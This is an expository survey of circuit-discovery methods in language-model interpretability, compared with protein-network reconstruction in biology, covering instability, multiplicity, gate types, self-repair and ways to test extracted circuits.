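Changing a prompt can alter the selected circuit even when the task stays the same. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) changed only the names in prompts for a task in which the model names the recipient. Gradient-based edge scores then selected different circuits, which overlapped less as the edge limit rose.

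Bayat Makou and colleagues measured this effect with a copying task. The model sees a sequence of unrelated words, then the start of the same sequence again, and must predict the next word. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how common they were in the training data, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. They ran the circuit search method ACDC on three fresh samples of prompts per condition in each of five models, which ranged from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and obtained 75 circuits. ACDC removes an edge if replacing its value changes the model's predictions by less than a threshold.

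In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 between two circuits from the same band and 0.366 between circuits from different bands. Most of the variation therefore did not come from how common the words were. Only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits for a band. Yet a circuit from one sample performed about as well on another sample's prompts, with accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017.

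A researcher who extracted only one circuit per band could easily have mistaken this sampling variation for a difference between common and rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three extractions per condition, and five for models with a billion or more parameters. Bootstrapping the edge scores, as Nikankin and colleagues did, can detect some of this instability before the search starts.

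### Ties and the ROBUST method

Protein networks often contain many trees with nearly the same total cost. A solver's choice among them can depend on the order in which a file lists the proteins. Bernett and colleagues designed ROBUST to collect many good but different trees and combine them:

1. Give each seed a prize so large that the tree will almost always include it. Give every other protein a small prize, a quarter of the lowest edge cost.
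2. Find a tree with the Goemans–Williamson algorithm.
3. Multiply the prizes of the non-seed proteins in that tree by 0.9, so that the next search prefers others.
4. Repeat until there are 30 trees or the search returns one it has already found.
5. Keep every protein that appears in at least 10% of the trees, along with all interactions between the kept proteins.

The small prizes are lower than the cost of any edge, so they don't add extra branches, but they can determine which of several trees with nearly equal costs is chosen.

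Suppose every edge in the example graph has weight 1 and only S and T are seeds. The routes through H and C now tie. If the solver picks H first, H's prize falls from 0.25 to 0.225, and the second tree goes through C. The third search can only repeat one of these trees, so the process stops. H and C each appear in half of the trees, and ROBUST keeps both routes. The chain through A and B never appears because its additional edge adds too much weight.

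Bernett and colleagues tested ROBUST on seed genes for 829 diseases. They shuffled the network 20 times for each set of seeds and compared the modules each tool returned. For at least three quarters of the diseases, ROBUST returned the same module every time. Shuffling the network and merging ordinary Steiner trees was less stable, because the solver kept finding similar trees. In a separate test on five diseases, ROBUST's modules also matched known disease genes better than those of three other tools in most settings.

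At the 10% threshold, a protein needs to appear in only three of 30 trees. ROBUST is therefore stable because it includes most of the alternatives rather than identifying the right one. It also had about as much hub bias as DIAMOnD and more than DOMINO, so its results can be stable and still biased.

ACDC has a similar problem in transformers. Chen and colleagues changed the order in which ACDC visits the attention heads within a layer, an order that has no meaning in the model. The resulting circuits had 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges appeared in all of them, and 608 appeared in at least one.

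### How many circuits can explain one behaviour

Rerunning a method shows only the alternatives it happens to find. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted all of them in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed the exclusive or of two inputs. They ran each of its possible circuits as a separate network and found 85 with perfect accuracy. On average, each of these had 536 consistent interpretations as a system of logic gates.

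The median number of explanations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five, although the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the components. No network had exactly one explanation. Networks that had to compute several functions at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity.

Exhaustive counting is impossible in a language model, so Chen and colleagues searched deliberately for alternatives in GPT-2. Their method learns which edges to keep by gradient descent. After finding one circuit, they added a penalty for reusing its edges:

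$$L = L_{\text{fidelity}}+\lambda_s L_{\text{sparsity}}+\lambda_c L_{\text{complete}}+\lambda_o L_{\text{overlap}}$$

The first three terms reward a circuit for performing the task, for having few edges, and for leaving the rest of the model unable to do the task. On the task of naming the recipient, the search found two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that each had perfect accuracy when every other edge was set to zero. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of their combined edges. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46, so the overlap was about twice what would be expected by chance, even though the search was designed to avoid it.

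*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested all 4,096 subsets of groups of 12 neurons. It used two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, where the intermediate answer is Simba and the final answer is Scar. Patching in the neurons' values from a question about the main character made three small language models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while patching 12 random neurons never did.

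In 17 of those 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. The counts for the three models were 3 of 10, 7 of 10 and 7 of 8. Such subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was unsure of its original answer and in 4 of the 13 where it was confident, although Yavuz chose the cut-off between unsure and confident after seeing some of the data.

This pattern could arise without separate mechanisms. If the neurons' effects simply added up, two disjoint subsets could each overturn the answer only if their combined effect was more than twice the model's original margin, which is easy when the margin is small. The effects were close to additive, so the disjoint subsets may mainly reflect how close the model was to changing its answer. The test also differs from the others because it looks for neurons that can change an answer rather than a circuit that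 can produce one.

### Whether different circuits are interchangeable

Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that their circuits do the same thing despite having different edges. They took the edges that appeared in all five conditions and added those found in only one. The added edges raised accuracy in the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much as in their own, which suggests that they were not specialised for their own condition's words. Except in the smallest model, the circuits also matched in 78% to 93% of cases on whether they answered a given prompt correctly.

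To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to either copy a word from the prompt or recall a memorised pair, depending on a cue. The circuits for these two rules had an overlap of only 0.21, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about circuits for naming the recipient in GPT-2 small. The study combined options from published software for seven research choices, including the scoring method, the values used to fill excluded edges and the measure of success. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the study's threshold. The median overlap between two of these circuits was 4%. The circuits behaved differently about 40% of the time, and Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.015.

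Mahale also translated each circuit into a short statement about how the model works, based on the circuit's size and where its components lie. Two randomly chosen analyses gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common placed it in late layers.

Some of this instability comes from differences in circuit size. A third of the circuits had only 10 edges, while others had thousands. If a circuit of 10 edges lies entirely inside one of 1,000, their overlap is only 1%. When Mahale compared only which layers circuits of equal size pointed to, the circuits disagreed 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits. The choice of prompts made almost no difference to the statements. The statements are much coarser than individual edges, so this is compatible with the unstable edges that Bayat Makou and colleagues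 found.

The two studies compared different kinds of circuits, so their results are compatible. Bayat Makou and colleagues used one search method and one threshold per model, and all their circuits in models above 70 million parameters recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Mahale's circuits came from different scoring methods and had to pass different tests. Circuits that do well on the same test may be interchangeable even if circuits that pass different tests are not. The studies also used different models and tasks, so a direct comparison would have to apply both approaches to the same model and task.

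Chen and colleagues make the stronger claim that several separate mechanisms are active in the model at once, but their own removal test gives a reason to doubt it. When they removed the first of their two circuits, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges were still in place. If the second circuit were independent, accuracy should have stayed high, unless the other remaining edges interfered. Both circuits may instead depend on the 96 edges they share.

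Other results from the study support this explanation. Eleven edges appeared in every one of a series of 20 circuits for the task, and these 11 alone achieved over 90% accuracy. Three of them alone achieved 86.7%. Removing any one of the three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, so testing one edge at a time would have suggested that none of the three mattered. Removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31%.

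Chen and colleagues respond that no edge is indispensable. When they split the prompts by word order and banned all three edges, they still found working circuits for each half. But when they banned the edges on the full task, the search found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy. Removing the three edges from circuits the search had already found reduced the circuits' average accuracy to 52%. Bayat Makou and colleagues say their results are compatible with several independent mechanisms, but that only targeted removal of several circuits could establish them.

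### What connection rules out

Requiring connection reduces the number of valid answers, but mainly by removing duplicates. Suppose a circuit in the example graph counts as valid if it recovers at least half of the full effect on T, treating each score as a one-step effect. The route through H carries 60% of the effect, and the other two routes together carry 40%, so every valid circuit must contain both edges through H. The other five edges can each be included or left out, which gives 32 valid circuits. If every edge must lie on a complete route, only four remain: H alone, H with C, H with the A–B chain, and all three routes.

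The 28 rejected circuits each behave exactly like one of these four, because stranded edges have no effect in the standard test. Requiring connected circuits therefore removes these duplicates and keeps the real alternatives. Méloux and colleagues required at least one path from input to output and still found 85 perfect circuits, but their rule allows additional edges that lead nowhere, so some of the 85 could be duplicates of this kind.

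Requiring circuits to reproduce more of the model's behaviour may narrow the choice further. Chen and colleagues ran another search method, Edge Pruning, with two objectives. The lowest overlap between any two circuits was 0.06 when they only had to choose the right name, and 0.34 when they had to match the model's predictions over the whole vocabulary. The stricter objective also gave larger circuits, with 499 edges on average instead of 320, which may account for part of the rise in overlap.

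A connected circuit may also find the answer differently from the way the model does. The three-edge circuit runs from the embeddings to the first MLP, then to the value input of an attention head in a late layer, then to the output. The head's query and key inputs carry only zeros, so it should attend equally to every earlier word. The giver's name appears twice in the prompt and the recipient's once. If the head suppresses the names it attends to, as some heads in GPT-2 small do, it would lower the giver's score more than the recipient's and leave the recipient ahead. The circuit would then be counting names rather than working out who received the object. This explanation is untested, but patching the head's attention pattern would help to check it.

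### When a consensus is informative

Researchers often combine several circuits by keeping the edges that recur, but the result may not work even if every original circuit does. For example, if one circuit uses S→H→T and another uses S→C→T, they share the nodes S and T but no edges. The union, which keeps every edge from every circuit, avoids this problem because each edge remains on a complete route from its original circuit. But the union can become very large. Chen and colleagues' 20 circuits averaged 929 edges, and their union had 7,382.

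Requiring an edge to appear in every circuit is usually too strict. If each run independently finds an edge with probability 0.9, the edge has a 73% chance of appearing in all 3 of 3 runs but only a 12% chance of appearing in all 20 of 20. Some of the shrinkage that Chen and colleagues report in the intersection of circuits would therefore occur even if the model had one stable mechanism.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found that a majority rule, which keeps edges that appear in at least three of five conditions, worked much better than keeping only the edges common to all five. The common edges recovered 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. They formed a single connected piece, so being connected was not enough to make them work. The majority rule closed at least 99% of the gap in every model above 70 million parameters, and it also worked on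 a second task, matching verbs to their subjects.

Taking the majority can still fail when circuits use different substitutes for the same step. If three circuits each use a different route through the example graph, every middle node appears in only a third of them, so only S and T appear in most of them. But the 11 edges common to Chen and colleagues' circuits worked well, probably because those circuits shared a short route that could do most of the task by itself.

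How often an edge recurs also depends on how the researcher chose the runs. In the directed example, the A–B chain is the answer in 60% of runs if β varies evenly from 0 to 1, but in only 20% if β varies evenly from 0 to 0.5. Neither figure is the probability that the chain is real. Recurrence can also reflect a bias that all the runs share, such as a preference for hubs.

Restoring all the edges between recurring nodes, as ROBUST does, is risky in a densely connected transformer. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested a similar expansion. They started with the edges common to all five conditions and restored every outgoing edge of the components involved. This raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest, so most of the largest model's apparent success came from edges that the consensus had not selected.

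It is safer to treat the consensus as a new circuit, remove its dead ends and measure its faithfulness from scratch. If it fails, the researcher can report the common part together with the alternatives for the missing steps. An integer program could search for those alternatives more systematically than repeated runs. After finding a circuit $C_1$ with $k$ edges, the researcher adds the constraint

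$$\sum_{e\in C_1}x_e\le(1-d)\,k$$

which requires the next circuit to leave out at least a fraction $d$ of those edges, and accepts it only if its total score is close to the best. Huang and colleagues used a similar rule for their brain-tumour network. In a transformer, the researcher can then run all the circuits on the same new prompts and check whether they make the same mistakes.

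## Testing the extracted mechanism

A connected circuit or a reconstructed pathway may score highly and still be wrong, so researchers need to test it against evidence that the selection method did not use. Biologists compare the pathway with curated ones, check whether it contains proteins that they withheld from the input, or perturb its proteins in living cells. Most language model behaviours have no curated mechanism to compare with, but researchers can perturb a model far more precisely than a cell.

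### How biologists judge a reconstruction

In *Performance Assessment of the Network Reconstruction Approaches on Various Interactomes* (2021), Arici and Tuncbag compared four methods on six human interactomes, which each had between 36,000 and 1.1 million interactions. They tuned the settings on four curated pathways from NetPath and tested the methods on the other 28. They split each pathway's proteins into five groups, gave each method four of the groups and checked whether it recovered the proteins in the fifth. They also checked how many of the pathway's interactions it found.

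Joining every pair of input proteins by shortest paths gave the highest recall of interactions and the lowest precision. A prize-collecting Steiner forest balanced the two best, with a recall of about 0.65. Two methods that spread a signal outward from the input proteins had similar precision but lower recall. The choice of interactome affected the recovery of interactions more than the recovery of proteins. Precision was lower with the largest interactome, probably because it contained more false interactions.

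Arici and Tuncbag's Steiner forest had a recall of 0.65, but the one in the PathLinker test described earlier recovered less than a tenth of the interactions. The difference probably comes mainly from the input. Ritz and colleagues supplied only receptors and regulators, whereas Arici and Tuncbag supplied four fifths of the pathway's proteins. If those proteins were chosen at random, both ends of an interaction would be in the input with a probability of about 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Arici and Tuncbag's version also restored the known interactions between selected proteins. Simply returning every known interaction between the input proteins could therefore give a recall close to 0.64, so their result is little evidence that the forest found missing steps.

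Finding the right proteins also doesn't guarantee finding the right interactions. In the Notch pathway, which helps determine a cell's type, the forest included the proteins JAK2, HES1 and HES5 but missed their interactions with another protein, STAT3. Recovering withheld proteins is difficult too, and Talluri and colleagues cite the comparison by Kersting and colleagues as evidence that current methods do it poorly.

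The laboratory experiments in earlier sections tested only a few proteins each. *Benchmarking causal reasoning algorithms for gene expression-based compound mechanism of action analysis* (Hosseini-Gerami, Higgins and colleagues, 2023) compared four algorithms on 269 compounds whose protein targets were already known. Each algorithm started from measurements of how a compound changed gene activity in cells and traced the changes back through a network of directed interactions. SigNet recovered the most targets, but the results depended heavily on which network each algorithm used.

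This standard is more independent than a curated pathway because the experimenters know which compound they added. But a compound may have unrecorded targets, and the test checks only where the signal starts, not the steps that follow. The algorithms' success also correlated somewhat with how well connected the targets were, so hub bias may have influenced the scores.

### Why curated pathways are a weak standard

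Pathway databases are incomplete, and they combine findings from many cell types and conditions, so they can list interactions that do not occur in the cells under study. Rubel and Ritz add in *Augmenting Signaling Pathway Reconstructions* that existing methods recover few of the listed interactions, which makes the new interactions these methods predict hard to trust.

The standard may not be independent of the input either. STRING's scores for physical interactions draw on text mining and curated databases as well as experiments, so an interaction may have a high score partly because curators have already placed it in a pathway. A method that favours high-scoring interactions will then do well on the test without discovering anything.

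Talluri and colleagues want to reduce these problems by using several kinds of standard. Their paper of August 2026 is a registered report, which sets out a study's methods before the main analysis, so it has no main results yet. They plan to run 14 algorithms on 822 data sets of four kinds:

| Data | Input | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| 22 curated pathways from the PANTHER database, plus variants | The pathway's receptors and transcription factors | The pathway's proteins and interactions |
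| 627 cancer cell lines | Genes with mutations or altered copy numbers, and unusually active transcription factors | Genes that the cells need to survive or multiply |
| 124 diseases | Genes linked to the disease by genetic surveys | Genes linked to it by curated knowledge or text mining |
| One experiment on the EGF receptor | Proteins whose phosphorylation changed after stimulation | Proteins in eight existing descriptions of the pathway |

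Only the curated pathways provide a standard for interactions. For that test, the team adds each pathway's own interactions to the STRING network, so that a method cannot fail just because the network lacks them. The standard for cancer cells comes from experiments that disable genes one at a time. The team does not expect a perfect match, because a gene can carry a signal without being essential to the cell, and an essential gene may play no part in the signal.

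Two parts of the plan would also be useful for testing circuits. First, the team chooses each algorithm's settings by the size and shape of the resulting networks, without looking at the standard, which avoids tuning the algorithm to the test. Second, it compares each algorithm with simple baselines, one of which returns every known interaction between the input proteins. That baseline would show how much of a result like the 2021 recall of 0.65 comes from the input alone.

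In a pilot study with seven algorithms and five pathways, no algorithm was best on every data set. The size of the reconstructed networks depended on the data as well as the settings, so the team now chooses settings separately for each data set.

### Four tests for a circuit

A researcher who has extracted a connected circuit from a transformer can test it in four steps:

1. Run the circuit alone, with corrupted values on every other edge, to find out whether it is sufficient for the behaviour.
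2. Remove the circuit from the model by corrupting its edges and leaving the rest intact, to find out whether the behaviour depends on it.
3. Cut each edge that the method added only for connection.
4. Compare the results with those of random circuits of the same size, made of complete routes from input to output.

In the directed example graph, the Steiner search returns the chain S→A→B→T. S→A and B→T score 0.9, but A→B scores 0.1 and is included only to connect them. Suppose the scores are one-step effects and the effects of the three routes from S to T (through H, through C and along the chain) add up. If the score of 0.1 is correct, the chain alone recovers 13% of the full effect on T, and cutting A→B in the full model leaves 87%. If the true value is 0.9, the chain recovers 58%, and cutting A→B leaves 42%.

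Cutting the edge removes 13% of the effect, so the step is real but minor. A large loss would have meant that the connection requirement had recovered a real step that the score missed, while no loss would have suggested that the requirement had introduced a spurious one. A route picked at random from the three recovers a third of the effect on average, so a chain that recovers 13% does worse than chance.

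The researcher must cut A→B in the full model. If the circuit is just the chain, A→B is part of its only route, so cutting it in the circuit removes the whole effect whichever value is correct.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

An edge can be part of the mechanism even if cutting it has no effect. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain this in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* by treating each node and its inputs as one of three gates. An *AND gate* needs all of its inputs, so cutting one does as much damage as cutting them all. An *OR gate* needs only one input, so cutting a single edge has no effect. In an *ADDER gate*, each input contributes its own share.

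Restoring clean values in a corrupted run gives the opposite pattern for AND and OR. One restored input is enough to activate an OR gate, but it does nothing for an AND gate whose other inputs are still corrupted. The direction of patching therefore determines which edges a method can find:

| Method | Cutting edges in a clean run | Restoring edges in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Testing edges in turn, as in ACDC | All AND edges, some OR edges | Some AND edges, all OR edges |
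| Gradient scores, as in edge attribution patching | All AND edges, no OR edges | No AND edges, all OR edges |
| Learning which edges to keep, as in Edge Pruning | All AND edges, some OR edges | Some AND edges, all OR edges |

All of these methods find ADDER edges in either direction. Most existing circuit searches work by cutting edges, which can miss inputs to an OR gate. When ACDC cuts the first of two inputs to an OR gate, the output doesn't change, so ACDC deletes that edge permanently. The second input is then essential, so ACDC keeps it. Which edge ACDC keeps depends on the order of testing, which helps to explain why reordering attention heads changes its circuits. Gradient methods score each edge while the others are intact, so both inputs look unimportant.

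A circuit needs only one input of each OR gate to reproduce the behaviour when it runs alone. Removing the circuit disables the behaviour only if the circuit contains every input of each OR gate, though one input of each AND gate is enough. The first two tests therefore detect different omissions, and a circuit can pass one and fail the other.

Chen, Yang and colleagues looked for these gates in GPT-2 small, using the task of naming the person who receives an object. They classified edges found only by cutting as AND, edges found only by restoring as OR, and edges found both ways as ADDER. They then removed one or two edges into the same node. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two ADDER edges did significantly more damage than removing one. Removing one OR edge had little effect, partly because of how they defined the group. Their rule can also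 split an OR gate, because ACDC finds one of the gate's inputs by both cutting and restoring, and the rule then classifies that edge as ADDER.

Combining the two directions in one search gave the more useful result. On three tasks, removing the combined circuits damaged the model more than removing circuits of the same size found by cutting alone, although the two kinds were about equally faithful when run by themselves. OR gates almost always received inputs from components with the same function, as one would expect of backups, while AND gates combined components with different functions.

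An OR gate could also explain the low score of A→B in a larger version of the example. Suppose B can get the information it needs from either A or another component, K. A still has strong effects through other nodes, and B still has a strong effect on T, but cutting A→B changes nothing because K takes over. Restoring A→B in a corrupted run reveals the connection. Using both directions gives four possible results:

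| Cutting A→B in a clean run | Restoring A→B in a corrupted run | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the output | Changes the output | A real step that contributes its own share |
| Changes the output | No change | B needs A together with another input |
| No change | Changes the output | B can use A but has a backup |
| No change | No change | The connection requirement probably invented the step |

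Even the last result isn't conclusive. B may need both A and K, while the route through H can replace B entirely. In that case, cutting A→B has no visible effect because H compensates, and restoring it has none because K is still corrupted. Cutting A→B again with H disabled would reveal the step's effect.

Real models have groups of edges like this, such as the three in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that seemed unimportant until two were removed at once. Testing all pairs would find such groups but takes many runs. An attention head in the last layer of GPT-2 small has 432 incoming edges, so checking just one of them against each of the others takes 431 runs. Restoring the edge takes only one more run, so it is a sensible first check.

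### Backup components and self-repair

Both inputs of an OR gate are active in a normal run, but other backups respond only after another component is disabled. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that disabling one attention layer of a language model caused another to compensate, and that late MLP layers normally lower the score of the model's most likely next token. The compensation occurred even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so might be expected to encourage backups.

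*Copy Suppression* (2023) describes two ways in which this *self-repair* happens when GPT-2 small names the recipient. If a researcher disables the three name movers, the heads that copy the correct name to the output, the two heads that suppress likely names have less to suppress, so the correct name regains some of its lead. This accounts for 39% of the self-repair. Other heads act as backups, paying more attention to the correct name and copying it to the output once the name movers are disabled.

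Researchers measure self-repair by comparing a head's own contribution with the effect of disabling it. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the correct name's logit, but disabling the head lowers that logit by only 0.4. The rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.6.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) made this kind of comparison for individual heads in the billion-parameter model Pythia-1B, on a million tokens of ordinary text. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, and the effect also appeared in models of other sizes and families. The repair was imperfect, so removing an important head will often still have an effect, but a smaller one than the head's own contribution.

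Self-repair affects the four tests differently. When the circuit runs alone, every edge outside it carries a fixed corrupted value, so outside components can't compensate for a removed head. In the full model they can, so the same head may be essential in the circuit but seem unimportant in the model. To measure the repair, a researcher can cut an edge twice, first holding all later components at their clean values and then letting them respond, and take the difference between the two results.

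Another approach is to disable several components at once. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which studies how models recover from corrupted text, replaces the attention patterns of four, six or all eight heads in a layer with uniform attention. Disabling all eight prevents any head in the layer from taking over another's function, though later layers may still compensate.

### Removing circuits for single prompts

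In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) applied the first and second tests to circuits for individual prompts. Gradient scores from a single prompt are noisy, so they wrote up to nine paraphrases of each question, built a circuit from the scores for each version, and kept the one that best matched the model on the original prompt. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, circuits with 5,000 of the model's 386,713 edges reached an average faithfulness of about 0.6 on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. With only the original prompt, the same scoring method needed about 200,000 edges.

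They measured faithfulness with a bounded score, related to the CMD metric:

$$\text{NDF}=1-\min\left(\left|\frac{L(M)-L(C)}{L(M)-L(M')}\right|,\,1\right)$$

Here $L$ measures how strongly the model or circuit favors the right answer, $M$ is the full model on the original prompt, $M'$ is the full model on the corrupted prompt, and $C$ is the circuit.

Wu and Barez then tested each *complement circuit*, which contains all the edges outside the selected circuit. On the multiple-choice questions, the complements scored only about 0.1 to 0.2, similar to randomly constructed circuits. They conclude that the selected circuits are necessary. This result is striking for the small circuits, because their complements still have almost 99% of the model's edges.

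However, the complements scored poorly for every selection method, including those whose own circuits were unfaithful, so a low complement score doesn't show that a circuit is good. To test whether the particular edges matter, a researcher should also remove random sets of edges of the same size and check whether the model does just as badly.

The score can also mislead because a circuit can score low for doing better than the full model. In one published example, the model's preference for the right answer was −0.04 on the original prompt and −0.16 on the corrupted one. The circuit's preference was higher, at 0.10, yet it scored 0. A complement could likewise score 0 even if its preference for the right answer were stronger than the full model's. Reporting $L(C)$ alongside the score would prevent this misreading.

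On astronomy questions, circuits built from a single prompt's scores did no better than randomly chosen edges until they included about 100,000 edges, a quarter of the model. Wu and Barez also kept the best of ten random circuits. These scored near 0.2 up to 50,000 edges, but beat the single-prompt circuits from there to about 200,000. If a method keeps the best of ten attempts, its random baseline should too, because selection alone can raise the score.

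### Circuits optimised for one behaviour

A search that optimises a circuit for one behaviour may find parts that together give the right output in a way the model doesn't use. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* tests for this in a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues divided the model's weight matrices into simple pieces called subcomponents. The model predicts "her" after "The princess lost" with a probability of 0.586, and they then looked for the subcomponents that make it do so.

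With everything outside the graph switched off, six subcomponents were enough to raise the probability to 0.895. The graph was easy to interpret. One route carried information from "princess", and the other used the verb "lost" to predict a pronoun. The graph also worked when the prompt began with "The lady" instead.

The team then ran an *adversarial ablation*. If the excluded subcomponents don't matter, switching them off in any combination, fully or partly, should be harmless. But when an optimiser searched for the most damaging combination, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The six subcomponents could promote the right word, but they did not suppress other parts of the model that promoted different words. Switching off all the excluded subcomponents at once had hidden this because it switched off those other parts too.

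A search that included the adversary produced a graph with 150 subcomponents, which kept the probability at 0.443 under the same attack. That is still below the model's 0.586, so even this graph is incomplete. The six-part graph might still fairly summarize what promotes "her", but it does not fully account for the prediction.

The small graph was connected, since both of its routes ran from a word in the prompt to the output, but it was still flawed. The best warning sign was that it outperformed the model, which can happen when a circuit leaves out components that work against the answer.

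Fitted graphs can also distort the third test, in which the researcher cuts single parts. In another example, the model closed an angle bracket with a probability of 0.547. In the full model, switching off the first attention layer that carried information about the bracket reduced this to 0.015. In the graph found for this behaviour, with everything else switched off, the same cut left the probability at about 1. Under adversarial ablation, the probability fell to 0.021, much closer to the full model's result.

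An adversarial test can be too strict, however, because with enough optimisation steps the adversary can combine many tiny effects that would never occur together in normal use. The team's error measure for the whole decomposition rose from 0.83 after about 20 steps to 40.2 after 320, and the team does not aim for complete robustness. Comparing two circuits under the same limited attack is therefore more informative than requiring either to survive every attack. A researcher with a component circuit could run a similar test by searching for the mix of clean and corrupted values on the excluded edges that does the most damage.

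### Models with planted circuits

These tests measure how a circuit behaves, but they cannot confirm that it has the right edges. The closest thing to a known answer is a model trained to contain a particular circuit, like the one in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers of this kind. Their training rewards chosen components for carrying out the steps of a known algorithm and discourages the others from affecting the output.

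InterpBench acknowledges that its models are very small and that each implements only one algorithm, whereas a language model does many things at once. It argues that a method that fails on these models will not work on large ones. Success is weaker evidence that a method will work on large models, because planted circuits may be tidier and have fewer backups than circuits that arise in ordinary training.

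No published study appears to have used planted circuits to test whether requiring connection helps. On three tasks in GPT-2 small, Wu and Barez found that circuits built backward from the output were about as faithful as those made of the top-scoring edges. But as the gates show, two circuits can be equally faithful even if only one contains all the edges the model uses. For a circuit of 10,000 edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, building backward took 24 seconds, while selecting the top-scoring edges took less than 0.1 seconds.

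A direct experiment could use InterpBench's models as follows:

1. Score every edge of each model once, with the same attribution method throughout.
2. Select as many edges as the planted circuit has, first by taking the top-scoring edges and then by using an integer program that requires connection.
3. Find the edges that appear in only one of the two selections. If both selections use the full budget, each has the same number of these edges.
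4. Compare what share of each group belongs to the planted circuit.

In the example graph with a budget of three edges, both selections contain S→A and B→T. The third edge is A→B in the connected selection and either S→H or H→T in the top-scoring selection. A→B is correct if the planted circuit is the chain through A and B, while either S→H or H→T is correct if the circuit is the route through H.

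Edges in the same model are not independent, so the researcher should count each model as one result. Without ties, one method must outperform the other in at least 53 of the 86 models for the difference to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided sign test. The researcher should also run each circuit alone and run the model with that circuit removed, because a method could select more of the planted edges than the other and still miss one that the circuit needs to work.

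Whether requiring connection helps probably depends on how accurate the edge scores are. If they are nearly perfect, the top-scoring edges already form the planted circuit and the requirement changes nothing. If they are very poor, the requirement may connect the wrong components. The researcher could therefore repeat the experiment with the scores of some planted edges set close to zero, as saturation would do, to find the error rate at which the requirement helps most. The researcher could also test a directed Steiner solver, with prizes from patching each node. Testing on models with several planted circuits, which InterpBench suggests building, would show whether the requirement joins parts of unrelated mechanisms.
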